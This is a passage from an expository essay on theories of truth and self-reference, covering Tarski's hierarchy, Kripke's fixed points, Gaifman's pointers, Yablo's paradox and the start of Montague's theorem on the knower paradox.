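The argument also assumes that we have accepted the axioms of S as a single infinite statement and not merely one at a time, and the new strength comes from this assumption. Someone who accepts each axiom of PA when it comes up, but has no view about all of them together, is not yet committed to PA being consistent.

### Infinite levels and the strength they add

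The levels can continue past the finite numbers. Let L_ω be the language that contains the predicates True₁, True₂, True₃ and so on, where ω is the first ordinal after all the finite ones. The next language, L_{ω+1}, has a truth predicate for L_ω. In it we can state that all the finite-level liars λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, … are true, which no finite level can do. Levels ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on follow, and ω·2 comes after all of these. This hierarchy, which logicians call ramified truth, can continue as long as natural numbers can code the ordinals used as subscripts, since otherwise the sentences would have no codes.

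Logicians often also measure the strength of such theories with ordinals. A property is progressive if it holds at a position exactly when it holds at all earlier positions. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal α is the principle that every progressive property holds at all positions below α. PA proves this principle for each ordinal in the series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but not for the limit of the series, ε₀, which is the first ordinal β with ω^β = β.

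The way PA climbs this series also explains what a truth predicate adds. Given a progressive property A, let J(b) be the property "for every a, if A holds at a, then A holds at a + ω^b". PA proves that J is progressive too. Showing that J holds at b therefore also shows that A holds at ω^b, which is much further along. Repeating the step with J in place of A goes further still, but each repetition makes the formula longer. PA can carry out any fixed number of repetitions, but it has no single formula that covers them all. With a truth predicate, we can write one, "for every n, the n-th result is true", and it implies that A holds at ε₀ itself. As in the proof of consistency, the truth predicate helps by turning an endless list of theorems into one statement.

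Each further level repeats this gain from a higher starting point. Write ε(α) for the α-th ordinal β with ω^β = β, so that ε(0) is ε₀. The limits for one predicate and for infinitely many appear in Carlucci and Zdanowski (2018), in *The strength of Ramsey Theorem for coloring relatively large sets*, who credit the first to Henryk Kotlarski and Zygmunt Ratajczyk:

| Truth predicates added to PA, with full induction | Transfinite induction for every ordinal below |
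|---|---|
| none | ε(0) |
| one | ε(ε(0)) |
| one for each natural number | the first β with ε(β) = β |

In the last two cases, the arithmetic theorems are exactly those that follow from PA with this much transfinite induction.

The theory in the last row also matches ACA₀⁺, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers without a notion of truth. The jump of a set X is the set of all programs that stop when they can look up which numbers are in X. The jump of the empty set encodes the answers to the ordinary halting problem. Taking the jump again encodes the answers to the halting problem for programs that can look up those first answers, and so on. The ω-jump of X combines all the finite jumps of X, and an axiom of ACA₀⁺ states that every set has an ω-jump.

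Carlucci and Zdanowski prove that PA with one truth predicate per natural number has the same arithmetic theorems as ACA₀⁺. ACA₀⁺ proves every arithmetic theorem of the other system because each proof uses only finitely many truth predicates, which can be defined from ω-jumps. The ω-jump of the empty set is enough to define the first predicate, the ω-jump of that set is enough for the second, and so on. For the converse, any model of PA with all its truth predicates can be extended to a model of ACA₀⁺ by adding every set of numbers computable from finitely many of the predicates. The extended model contains the ω-jump of each of its sets, because that ω-jump can be computed from the truth predicate one level up.

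They also show that, over a weak base theory, the ω-jump axiom of ACA₀⁺ is equivalent to a theorem about colouring sets of numbers. A finite set of numbers is exactly large if it has one more member than its smallest member, as {2, 5, 9} does. The theorem states that however the exactly large sets are coloured red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose exactly large subsets all have the same colour. The strength of the truth hierarchy therefore doesn't come just from its vocabulary, since a theorem of ordinary combinatorics can require the same strength.

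### How far up should we trust the hierarchy?

The higher levels are useful only to someone who has reason to believe them. The natural argument for a level is by transfinite induction, which infers that the level is sound because all the levels below it are. That argument works only if the levels below are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a lowest member. A cautious reasoner might therefore accept level α only after proving, at levels already accepted, that the ordinals up to α are well-ordered. (A program deciding whether to trust its successor faces a similar choice.) Each new level allows proofs of well-ordering for larger ordinals, and those proofs then justify higher levels.

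In the 1960s Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently concluded that a climb of this kind ends at an ordinal called Γ₀. To reach it, we need a family of functions named after Oswald Veblen. Let φ(0, β) be ω^β and φ(1, β) be ε(β). Let φ(2, β) run through the ordinals that ε leaves unchanged, and in general let each function run through the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. The last row of the table above is then φ(2, 0). Now use each result as the next index:

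γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = φ(1, 0) = ε₀, γ₃ = φ(ε₀, 0), γ₄ = φ(γ₃, 0), ...

Γ₀ is the limit of this series. Many logicians regard it as the limit of predicative reasoning, which takes the natural numbers as given and otherwise obeys Russell's vicious-circle principle.

Weaver claims to go past it. He adds to S the truth predicates for all levels and one more predicate, Acc(a), which expresses that we accept the hierarchy up to level a. It has two kinds of axioms:

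- Acc(a) holds if and only if Acc(b) holds for every level b below a.
- For every axiom A of the theory at level a, if Acc(a), then A.

In the resulting theory, H(S), using level a requires a proof of Acc(a), which takes transfinite induction up to a. H(S) cannot reach very high levels by itself. But Weaver argues that, for any S, whoever accepts S should also accept H(S), and therefore H(H(S)), H(H(H(S))) and so on.

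The central lemma is that if H(S) has transfinite induction up to γₙ, it proves transfinite induction up to γₙ₊₁ for the language of S. Take the stack H(H(H(PA))). It proves transfinite induction up to γ₂ for the language of H(H(PA)). By the lemma, this gives γ₃ for the language of H(PA), and then γ₄ for the language of PA. Each step down the stack of theories is a step up the series of ordinals. With all finite stacks together, Weaver reaches every ordinal below Γ₀. One more application of H turns this endless list of results into a single statement, just as at ε₀, and passes Γ₀. (His paper simplifies an argument from 2005, after Asger Ipsen found an error in the proof of an important lemma. Weaver maintains that the lemma itself is correct.)

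Weaver calls the standard analysis "utter nonsense", mainly because he thinks it confuses induction with recursion. At stage n it establishes induction up to γₙ for sets, meaning that any progressive set of ordinals contains everything below γₙ. Moving to stage n + 1 requires recursion, which means constructing a new object at every position up to γₙ from the objects before it. Weaver holds that a predicativist cannot infer this recursion from the induction. If predicativists could make that inference in general, they could use the general principle to get beyond Γ₀. To stop exactly at Γ₀, they would have to be able to make the inference at every stage without ever recognizing that they always can.

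That is a real difficulty for the standard view, but a defender can accept the description and reply that perhaps each instance of the inference is justified while the general principle is not. The defender can also question Weaver's own way past Γ₀, which requires accepting all the finite stacks at once. His theorem shows how strong his theories are, but whether they are predicative depends on whether someone entitled to every step is also entitled to the statement that every step is sound. If so, Γ₀ is not the limit of predicative reasoning.

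### Levels with no bottom

So far every hierarchy has had a lowest level. Yablo's paradox, which Stephen Yablo described in 1985, shows why this matters:

S₀: For every k > 0, Sₖ is not true.
S₁: For every k > 1, Sₖ is not true.
S₂: For every k > 2, Sₖ is not true.

And so on. The references never form a loop, but the list is contradictory:

1. Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then none of the later sentences is true.
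2. In particular, Sₙ₊₁ is not true. But all the sentences after Sₙ₊₁ are untrue as well, which is just what Sₙ₊₁ states. So Sₙ₊₁ is true, a contradiction.
3. Hence no sentence on the list is true.
4. But then every sentence after S₀ is untrue, so S₀ is true, which contradicts line 3.

A hierarchy of languages L₀, L₋₁, L₋₂ and so on could descend without end, with each language's truth predicate applying only to sentences of lower languages. If S₀ is in L₀, S₁ in L₋₁, S₂ in L₋₂, and so on, and each sentence uses the truth predicate of its own language, then every sentence refers only to lower levels, as Tarski's rule requires, but the contradiction remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that sorting sentences into levels is not enough, and that the levels must also be well-founded.

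Yablo's list would be consistent if each sentence referred to only finitely many later ones. Logicians disagree about whether the list is free of self-reference. Yablo thinks it is, but Graham Priest does not. One conjecture is that every paradoxical pattern of reference contains either a loop or a pattern like Yablo's. Michał Walicki proved this in 2019 for some classes of infinite patterns, but the general case is open. A hierarchy with well-founded levels excludes both patterns, so its safety does not depend on whether the conjecture is true.

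The conclusion about descending levels needs qualifying, because Tarski's approach allows descending chains of languages, as the philosopher Saul Kripke remarked in 1975. Several writers assumed that he had a simple argument in mind. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, these mention finitely many languages, and finitely many languages have a lowest one, so no proof can reach a contradiction. This shows that the axioms have a model, but the model may be nonstandard, with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019), Kripke explained that his descending hierarchy is a standard model. He had relied on Joseph Harrison's 1968 work on pseudo-well-orderings. A computer can calculate the order of any two positions in such an ordering, and the ordering contains endless descending chains, but no formula of arithmetic defines any of these chains.

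Kripke adds that Yablo's paradox later helped to interpret this result. Each sentence in Yablo's list has to refer to all the later ones, so each language has to be able to describe the chain of languages below it. In a standard model, languages that could all do this would produce the contradiction. Kripke's hierarchy can therefore exist only because its languages cannot do this. A lowest level is still the safer choice for someone designing a hierarchy, since it prevents the contradiction whatever the languages can describe.

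### Does one level settle the next?

*Satisfaction Is Not Absolute* (Hamkins and Yang, 2013) proves that, at every finite level of the hierarchy, truth can vary even when the natural numbers are fixed. Two models of set theory can have the same natural numbers, with the same sums and products, but differ on which sentences of arithmetic are true. They can also have the same arithmetic truths (True₁) but differ on truth about arithmetic truth (True₂).

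The second case works like this:

1. Start with a suitable model M₁ of set theory that has nonstandard numbers. Let N be its number structure together with True₁.
2. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of L₁ defines True₂ in N. It follows that there are two sentences σ and τ which no ordinary formula of L₁ can tell apart, although in M₁ σ is true₂ and τ is not.
3. N then has a symmetry that moves τ to σ. This is a rearrangement of the numbers that preserves all sums, all products and True₁.
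4. Make a copy M₂ of M₁ and use the symmetry to relabel its numbers. M₂ has the same N as M₁. But σ now occupies the place that τ had, so in M₂ σ is not true₂.

The axioms for truth do not always single out one truth predicate. Stanisław Krajewski showed in the 1970s that one model of arithmetic can have two different truth predicates that both satisfy Tarski's clauses and full induction. If the clauses always singled out one predicate, then by a theorem of Evert Beth they would define truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

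Hamkins and Yang conclude that arithmetic truth is not definite merely because the numbers are, and that anyone who believes it is definite needs a further argument. An obvious objection is that such examples always involve nonstandard numbers. Since numbers code sentences, these models contain "sentences" of nonstandard length. The two models disagree only about those, and agree on any sentence that a person or a machine could write out in full. Hamkins and Yang answer that this objection relies on a prior notion of "standard", which varies between models of set theory.

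Roman Kossak objected that σ changes its meaning between the models, since in M₂ it has the role that τ had in M₁. Hamkins and Yang reply that σ has the same symbols in the same order in both models, and that its meaning depends on these. They also cite an example by Jim Schmerl in which the two truth predicates differ so much that no symmetry connects them, which answers Kossak's objection more directly. Still, the theorem shows only that definite numbers do not guarantee definite truth, and does not show that any sentence of ordinary length lacks a definite truth value.

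Hamkins and Yang show that two models can share their natural numbers and a computable ordering of them, yet the ordering can be well-founded according to one model and not the other. This is possible because no formula of arithmetic picks out the computable orderings that are well-founded. A program can therefore order the levels of its hierarchy and correctly report which of any two is higher, even though no arithmetical test can determine in every such case whether the levels go down forever.

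## What do fixed levels rule out, and can levels be found in use instead?

In Tarski's hierarchy, the level of a sentence depends only on its wording. A sentence that contains the predicate True₂ belongs to L₂ or higher, whatever it is about. This makes it easy to check that a sentence is safe from paradox, but it also rules out many statements about truth that would cause no paradox.

### Nixon, Jones and Dean

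Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gave the standard example, which concerns Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Jones's only statement about Watergate, J, is that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. One of Nixon's statements about Watergate, N, is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Kripke supposes only that Nixon's other statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, say two of each.

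1. Suppose J is true. Then N is true, because J is all that Jones has said. Nixon now has three true statements and two false ones, so J is false.
2. Suppose J is false. Then N is false too. Nixon now has three false statements out of five, so J is true.

If one fact changes so that three of the four other statements are false, those three are already a majority of the five, so J is true whether N is true or false. N is then true as well. If three of the four are true instead, J and N are both false.

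The two remarks are worded the same in every case, so their wording alone can't show whether they are paradoxical. In a story Kripke tells, Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell regarded this as the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was true if and only if it was false. Kripke concludes that a theory of truth must allow ordinary statements to risk being paradoxical. Bolander's introspective robot faces the same risk.

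Fixed levels prevent paradox, but they also rule out harmless cases. Suppose J uses a predicate "false" of level m and N uses a predicate "true" of level n. J covers N only if m is higher than n, and N covers J only if n is higher than m. No choice of levels meets both requirements, even when three of Nixon's other statements are false and both remarks are plainly true. At least one speaker has to exclude the other's remark, which he did not mean to do.

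Speakers also rarely know how high a level they need. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Dean has to know the levels of those statements to choose a subscript for "false". But Nixon may have said that his aide Haldeman told the truth in calling Dean a liar. The level of that statement depends on what Haldeman said, which may depend in turn on what Dean said. If Dean chooses too low a level, his assertion won't cover some of Nixon's statements.

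Nixon might now reply that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. If one of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's reply is false, and we can tell this without assessing Dean's remark. If Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also all false, Dean's remark is true, but we have to assess Nixon's reply first to know this. With different facts the order is reversed. If one of Nixon's other statements is true and Dean's other statements are all false, then Dean's remark is false, which makes Nixon's reply true. Dean's remark needs the higher level in the first case and Nixon's reply needs it in the second, so no assignment of levels in advance suits both.

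### No law for every level

Fixed levels also rule out general laws that cover the whole hierarchy. For example, a conjunction at any level is true if and only if both its parts are true. We can state this law in L₁ for the sentences of L₀, in L₂ for the sentences of L₁, and so on. But we cannot state it for all levels in any one language of the hierarchy, because that language would need a truth predicate for its own sentences. Adding infinite levels does not help, since in L_{ω+1} we can state the law for every finite level but not for L_{ω+1} itself. Simple type theory has a similar gap, because it needs separate comprehension axioms for each type.

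Yet accounts of the hierarchy often seem to state such laws. An example is "At every level, the next truth predicate applies to exactly the true sentences of that level." The word "true" here has no subscript, and any subscript we gave it would be too low for some of the levels the sentence is meant to cover.

In *A new defense of Tarski’s solution to the liar paradox*, Sher (2022) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Vann McGee, who held that Tarski's solution gives up the hope of self-understanding because each language can describe only fragments of human thought and talk. Sher replies that a theory in the hierarchy can describe human thought as fully as we like, and only has to leave out the claim that it is itself true. This is a minor limitation for a single claim, but it means that a theory with infinitely many axioms cannot state that all of them are true.

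On the general laws, Sher compares the hierarchy with set theory, which nobody rejects even though there is no set of all sets. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an axiom such as "every set has a power set" covers all sets in one sentence, while the hierarchy cannot cover all its levels in one sentence.

Her better answer is that the clauses for "and", "not" and "all" are the same at every level. Anyone who has worked through the first few levels understands the pattern and can apply it to any further level that comes up. Other philosophers similarly treat laws about the hierarchy as schemas, which are patterns with a blank for the level. With a schema we can assert each instance, but we cannot deny the law, because the denial would be that *some* level breaks it, and this is again a statement about all the levels. A robot could use the schema as a rule for writing new sentences,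 but it could not believe the law itself.

### Are the levels ad hoc?

In 1992 Richard Kirkham objected that Tarski had no reason to separate object language from metalanguage except to escape the liar paradox. Sher notes that many philosophers share this view and that few have tried to refute it.

Sher's own reply starts from the purpose of the concept of truth. People want to know what the world is like but make mistakes, so they need to separate claims that get the world right from claims that do not. Such a judgment requires a claim about the world, a standpoint from which one can see both the claim and the world, and a standard of correctness. Sher argues that the T-schema should apply only where all three are present. The liar sentence has no link to the world except through itself and offers no standpoint outside itself. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", fails for the same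 reason, although it leads to no contradiction. Its exclusion supports her case, since someone who only wanted to stop contradictions would have no need to exclude it.

The principle justifies levels of some kind, but it doesn't justify fixing them by the wording. Sher says that J and N fail her test "under the given circumstances", when Nixon's other statements are evenly divided between true and false. If three of the four were false instead, those three would link J to the world, so her principle ought to admit J. Tarski's hierarchy would still exclude J in the sense Jones intended. Sher regards the theories of Tarski and Kripke as two formal versions of one principle, but Kripke's fits it better in this case.

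Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, gives a different reply. Anyone who speaks a language has some grasp of the conditions under which its sentences are true, but mostly cannot state them. Glanzberg calls the work of stating them "reflection". Tarski's definition of truth for arithmetic is a successful example, and it produces a predicate that the language of arithmetic cannot define. For richer languages, a first attempt is likely to be incomplete, and the next attempt can include the first in what it describes. On this account, the levels are successive attempts to describe one language, and we should expect several of them even if the liar paradox had never been discovered.

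Glanzberg accepts that the reply has limits. It requires truth to have an underlying nature that reflection can uncover, so deflationists, who hold that the equivalence of "φ is true" with φ is nearly all there is to truth, cannot use it. The difficulty of the task also explains only why an attempt may fail. The claim that every attempt must fail still rests on the liar, so the reply weakens the charge considerably but does not fully answer it.

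### Levels that depend on the facts

Zermelo's set theory dropped Russell's type labels. It has one kind of variable, and the level of a set depends on its members. Kripke compares this change to his own theory of truth, which has a single truth predicate and where the level of a sentence depends on what the sentence is about.

Start with an ordinary language for boxes and numbers and add one predicate T, for "true". T may apply to any sentence, including sentences that contain T, but it may also be partial: it holds of some sentences, fails of others, and is undefined for the rest. We then need rules for compound sentences with undefined parts. Kripke mainly uses the strong three-valued tables of Stephen Kleene. When both parts have values, they agree with ordinary logic. The other cases are these:

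| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | undefined | false | undefined | true |
| false | undefined | true | false | undefined |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

A compound sentence has a truth value whenever its known parts are enough to determine one. "Everything is F" is false if any instance is false, true if all instances are true, and otherwise undefined.

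The construction then proceeds in stages:

1. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. Sentences that can be settled without T, such as "The black box is on the floor", have their values already.
2. At stage 1, T holds of the sentences that were true at stage 0 and fails of those that were false. This settles further sentences, such as "'The black box is on the floor' is true".
3. Each later stage applies the same rule to the results of the stage before.
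4. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, which combines their results. Stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow.

Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value at every later stage. Kleene's tables assign a value only when no way of filling the gaps could change it, so new values for T cannot change a value already assigned. Stage 1 keeps every value from stage 0, because T had no values at stage 0 that could change. If stage n + 1 keeps every value from stage n, then every sentence with a value at stage n + 1 keeps it at stage n + 2. A phrase like "has no value yet" would break this pattern. "The sentence 'Snow is white is true' has no value yet" would be true at stage 0 and false at stage 1, so the language must exclude such phrases.

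The growth must also end, because the language has a fixed stock of sentences and a process that settled new ones at every stage would run out of them. At some stage the interpretation of T stops changing. This interpretation is a fixed point, meaning that T holds of exactly the sentences that are true under it. At a fixed point, φ and T(⌜φ⌝) always have the same value or both lack one, so the language contains its own truth predicate. Reflective oracles, a device for programs that reason about one another, also rest on a fixed point.

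For the language of arithmetic, the process stops at the first ordinal that is not the length of any computable ordering of the numbers. No machine could carry out all the stages one by one. The construction proves that a suitable interpretation of T exists but does not give a procedure for finding the value of every sentence.

Other fixed points exist, but the one built from an empty T is the least of them, since any sentence with a value there has the same value in all the others. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point. This definition makes precise the older idea that we can trace a grounded sentence's value back to facts that do not involve truth. The level of a grounded sentence is the first stage at which it has a value.

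### Five cases

In the Nixon and Jones example, we now assume that three of Nixon's other four statements are false and that none of the four mentions truth. Kripke says that his method extends to the word "most" but leaves out the details. The natural rule is that "most of these five are false" becomes true once three of the five are false, and false once three are true.

| Stage | Nixon's other four | J | N |
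|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | three false, one true | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | the same | true | undefined |
| 2 | the same | true | true |

At stage 1, T has values for the four ordinary statements, and the three false ones are enough to settle J. N depends on J, so it is true only from stage 2. Nixon then has a second true statement, but three of his five are still false, so J keeps its value. Jones is at level 1 and Nixon at level 2, though neither had to choose a level. In the case of Nixon and Dean, the construction correctly gives Dean the higher level under one set of facts and Nixon the higher level under the other.

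When two of Nixon's other statements are true and two are false, J is undefined at stage 1 because its value depends on N. N depends on J in turn, so neither ever receives a value. The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝), never receives one either. T is undefined for λ at stage 0, so λ is undefined, so T is undefined for λ at stage 1, and so on at every later stage. No other fixed point can give λ a value, since T(⌜λ⌝) would need to have both the same value as λ and the opposite value. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no value in any fixed point.

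The truth-teller τ, equivalent to T(⌜τ⌝), is also undefined at every stage. But if we start with a T that already holds of τ and is otherwise undefined, τ is true at the first stage and stays true at every later stage and in the resulting fixed point. We could also start with τ false. The truth-teller is therefore ungrounded but not paradoxical. Sher objects that, in Kripke's theory, the truth-teller is true at some levels and false at others. But those values come from different starting assumptions. When T starts out empty, the truth-teller has no value at any level.

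Nixon and Dean can end up in the same position. If all their other statements are false, then Dean's remark is true if and only if Nixon's is false, and nothing settles which one is true. Dean's remark is true in some fixed points and Nixon's is true in others. The sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is also ungrounded. Some fixed points make it true, but none can make it false, because its negation would then be true, and that would make the sentence itself true.

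### How much of Tarski's hierarchy comes back?

Kripke shows that his single truth predicate T can be used to define Tarski's truth predicate for every finite level. Let A₁(x) be the formula "x is a sentence without T", which depends only on how x is spelled, and define True₁(x) as "T(x) and A₁(x)". For the liar sentence, T is undefined but A₁ is false, so the conjunction is false by Kleene's table. True₁ therefore has a value for every sentence, and it holds of exactly the true sentences without T. True₂ is defined the same way, with "x is a sentence whose only truth predicate is True₁" in place of A₁(x), and so on for higher levels.

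In 1991 Solomon Feferman published a theory, now called KF for Kripke and Feferman, that describes Kripke's fixed points by axioms instead of constructing one. It adds the truth predicate T to Peano arithmetic, allows induction for formulas containing T, and uses classical logic. According to Glanzberg, KF defines the truth predicates of the ramified hierarchy for every level below ε₀, and it has the same arithmetic theorems as a ramified theory of sets of that height. KF stops at ε₀ because showing that the predicate at level α works requires transfinite induction up to α, and KF's induction axioms provide this for each ordinal below ε₀ but not for ε₀ itself. A version of KF with a stronger treatment of schemas reaches Γ₀.

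So one predicate without subscripts can replace a long series of predicates with subscripts. Another theory, FS, named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, is closer to Tarski's original clauses but recovers only the finite levels. FS also has a defect. For some property, it proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but it also proves that not every number has it.

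It is less clear that Kripke's predicate restores the general laws. With Kleene's tables, even "Every true sentence is true" has no value in the least fixed point. Its instance for the liar is "If λ is true, then λ is true", which is undefined because both halves are. Kripke's construction also works with other rules, provided that new values for T never overturn old ones. Bas van Fraassen's alternative counts a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling the gaps. The laws of classical logic then hold, and the language can state that everything provable in logic is true. But "λ or not λ" is then true although neither half is, which violates Tarski's clause for "or". KF avoids this choice by stating its laws in classical logic about a predicate whose own logic has gaps. For example, it proves that if A and "if A then B" are true, so is B.

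### What the fixed point cannot express

The liar sentence is not true in the least fixed point, since T never comes to hold of it. But the language of the fixed point cannot express this. The obvious candidate, ¬T(⌜λ⌝), is undefined, like λ itself. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty revenge, because a new version of the paradox uses the notion that solved the old one. Here the solution was that the liar lacks a truth value. If the language could express this lack, the strengthened liar would bring the contradiction back.

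Kripke considers a repair, which he calls closing off:

1. Take the least fixed point and stipulate that T is false of every sentence of which it does not hold.
2. T does not hold of λ, so ¬T(⌜λ⌝) is now true.
3. λ is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝), so λ is now true as well.
4. But T is false of λ. T is therefore no longer the truth predicate of this language. It describes truth in the language as it was before the repair.

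KF has the same peculiarity of proving the liar sentence and also proving that the liar sentence is not true. A truth predicate for the repaired language has to come from a metalanguage, because Tarski's theorem requires this of any classical language that can describe its own sentences.

Kripke concedes all this. He builds his stages in a set-theoretic metalanguage, notions such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" also belong to that metalanguage, and he doubts that any language could express everything. "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us," he writes. He argues in defence that people use the word "true" long before they reflect on how it works, and that the fixed point models this earlier stage of language. Talk about ungrounded sentences belongs to a later stage of language.

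### The same words on two lines

Gaifman (1992) argues in *Pointers to Truth* that this defence puts the problem in the wrong place. His example needs no theory. Suppose line 1 of a page reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true", and line 2 repeats it word for word.

Line 1 contains a liar sentence, "The sentence on line 1 is not true." Any attempt to evaluate it is circular, so we conclude that it is not true. When we write this conclusion on line 2, in the same words, we seem to have said something correct. The reasoning is simple, yet Kripke's theory gives neither line a truth value. Gaifman thinks that a theory that goes through infinitely many stages and still cannot make sense of line 2 has barely begun to solve the problem.

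Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that "true" works somewhat like "here" or "now", which refer to different places and times on different occasions. He keeps Tarski's subscripts but has the context supply them. Let the index of "true" on line 1 be i. The sentence cannot be true at index i, because it would then also be not true at i. Since that is what it states, it is true at index i + 1. We notice no contradiction because the index rises when we move from the sentence to our verdict on it. The liar λ₁ in Tarski's hierarchy was likewise not true₁ but true₂, except that its subscript was written in the sentence.

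Kripke had already objected that speakers do not know how high an implicit subscript they need. This objection is weaker if the context supplies the index, since a context can include facts that the speaker does not know. But raising the index does not solve the Nixon and Dean case. If their remarks have different indices, only one of them can cover the other. For each remark to cover the other, both need the same index, and truth at that index must apply to sentences that use truth at that index. A theory of indices therefore needs something like Kripke's construction within each index.

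Gaifman objects that the index doesn't explain the difference between the two lines. We can define a new word, "true*", that means in every context what "true" means on line 1. We then rewrite line 1 as "The sentence on line 1 is not true*." The same argument as before shows that this sentence is not true*. If we write that conclusion on line 2, the same words again fail on line 1 and succeed on line 2, although no word has changed its meaning.

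That argument assumes that the two lines differ in truth value. A defender of indices can deny this and hold that both lines are untrue at i and both are true at i + 1. The disagreement is then about whether the author of line 1 has, in the end, stated a truth. Gaifman thinks not, and cites a puzzle from the medieval philosopher Buridan in which Plato says that what Aristotle is saying is not true, while Aristotle says the same of Plato. Neither says anything true, but a bystander who says that Plato's remark is not true is right. It does seem odd to credit Plato and Aristotle with a truth that only the bystander could state.

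### Gaifman's evaluation of tokens

Gaifman gives truth values to tokens, that is, to particular occurrences of a sentence, rather than to the sentence as a string of words. (To cover sentences that nobody has written down, his general theory uses "pointers", which can be any objects that stand for sentences.) A token calls the tokens on which its value depends. Each token receives the value true, false or GAP, and GAP means that evaluation has failed and that we have recognised the failure. There are three groups of rules:

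- The standard rules are the usual ones. A token of "q is true" has the value of q if q is true or false, and a disjunction is true as soon as one part is.
- The main gap rule deals with loops. Suppose that some tokens without values all depend on one another, that they wait for nothing outside the group, and that no other rule gives any of them a value. Then all of them receive GAP together.
- The jump rules let tokens outside the loop talk about the failure. If q has GAP and a token of "q is true" has no value yet, the token is false. A token of "q is not true" is then true.

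The token on line 1 is a loop by itself and receives GAP. The token on line 2 is not part of the loop, and by the jump rule it is true. If line 3 reads "The sentence on line 2 is not true", it is false, and a line 4 that says the same about line 3 is true. In Kripke's theory all these lines lack a value, however long the list is. Gaifman calls such a sentence a black hole, because every attempt to describe its truth value also lacks a value.

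His larger example has four speakers and a conjecture, due to someone called McX, that has nothing to do with any of them:

| Speaker | Claim | If the conjecture is false | If the conjecture is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Either the conjecture is true or Jill's claim is false | GAP | true |
| Jill | Jack's claim is true | GAP | true |
| Joan | Jill's claim is not true | true | false |
| John | Jill's claim is not true and Joan's is not true | false | false |

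If the conjecture is false, Jack is right if and only if Jill's claim is false, and Jill is right if and only if Jack is. Their claims form a loop, and both fail. Joan's claim is outside the loop, so she can truthfully report that theirs fail. John is wrong because Joan is right. If the conjecture is true, one disjunct of Jack's claim is true and no loop forms.

In Gaifman's system, tokens get levels only after evaluation. A token's level is roughly the number of nested jumps its value needs. If the conjecture is false and at level 0, Jack and Jill are also at level 0, and Joan and John are at level 1. Kripke's hierarchy of stages fits entirely inside Gaifman's level 0 because it never uses a jump. Gaifman proves that applying the rules in any order gives the same result. He also proves that two tokens of one sentence can differ only if one of them has GAP, and that the other is then exactly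 one level higher.

A drawback of Gaifman's method is that one has to keep track of each occurrence of a sentence. In ordinary semantics, a sentence's truth value depends only on its words and what they refer to, but for Gaifman it also depends on the token's position in a network. Keeping track is not hard for a machine whose log gives every entry its own number. If each token depends on only finitely many others, every gap has some other token that truly reports it, so there are no black holes. Black holes can still occur in some infinite networks, when the language can describe which token stands for which sentence and Gödel's coding is available. More elaborate rules remove some of them. Gaifman thinks it likely that any rich language will have a few, but he has no proof.

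### Starting again from the fixed point

Glanzberg accepts the return to a metalanguage and makes it part of the theory. He considers the Nixon and Dean example decisive against Tarski's fixed levels, so he puts a whole Kripke construction on each level. Nixon, Dean and Jones can then all talk about one another within the first level.

The second level begins when someone notices that the liar is not true according to the first. Let E be the set of sentences of which T holds in the least fixed point. Glanzberg treats E as an ordinary set that the language can describe, and runs Kripke's construction again from the start. The new truth predicate holds of "λ is not in E", which states the fact that was out of reach on the first level. The second level has a liar of its own, which requires a third level, and so on. If the series had a top, the paradox would return there. Contexts serve as labels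 for the levels, much as in Burge's theory, but a speaker moves to a new context only by reflecting on the truth predicate.

Glanzberg argues that this view still leaves us with one concept of truth, by comparing truth with proof. No single formal theory captures everything we would accept as a proof in arithmetic, and for each theory there is a stronger one, yet we do not conclude that there are many concepts of arithmetical proof. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a stronger theory of arithmetic accepts the weaker one as correct and adds to it, whereas each new level of truth begins from a fault in the level before. He also admits that this view allows no final theory of truth, so the second loss remains. But speakers meet it less often than they do with fixed levels, where every remark about another remark needs a higher level, because here only remarks about the failures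 of a whole level need one.

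## Can an agent reason about its own knowledge without contradiction?

Assumptions about knowledge can lead to a contradiction, even though knowledge looks like a safer notion than truth because no one has to know every truth. Bolander's argument about the introspective robot relied on a schema that made the robot omniscient, but much weaker assumptions are enough.

The sentence "No one knows this sentence" leads to a contradiction called the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. If the sentence is false, then someone knows it. But no one can know a falsehood, so the sentence must be true. Anyone who has followed this argument now knows that it is true, which makes it false. The liar sentence contradicts itself directly, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this contradiction also depends on an agent who can go through the proof.

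### Montague's theorem

Let K be a predicate of codes, with K(⌜φ⌝) for "the agent knows φ". Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments*, characterises knowledge by four principles, which apply to all sentences φ and ψ:

- Truth: K(⌜φ⌝) → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Trust: K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝). The agent knows every instance of Truth.
- Arithmetic: K(⌜φ⌝), if φ is a theorem of arithmetic.
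- Closure: K(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (K(⌜φ⌝) → K(⌜ψ⌝)). The agent knows what follows from its knowledge.

Montague's theorem states that arithmetic together with these principles is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence κ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know κ":

1. κ ↔ ¬K(⌜κ⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
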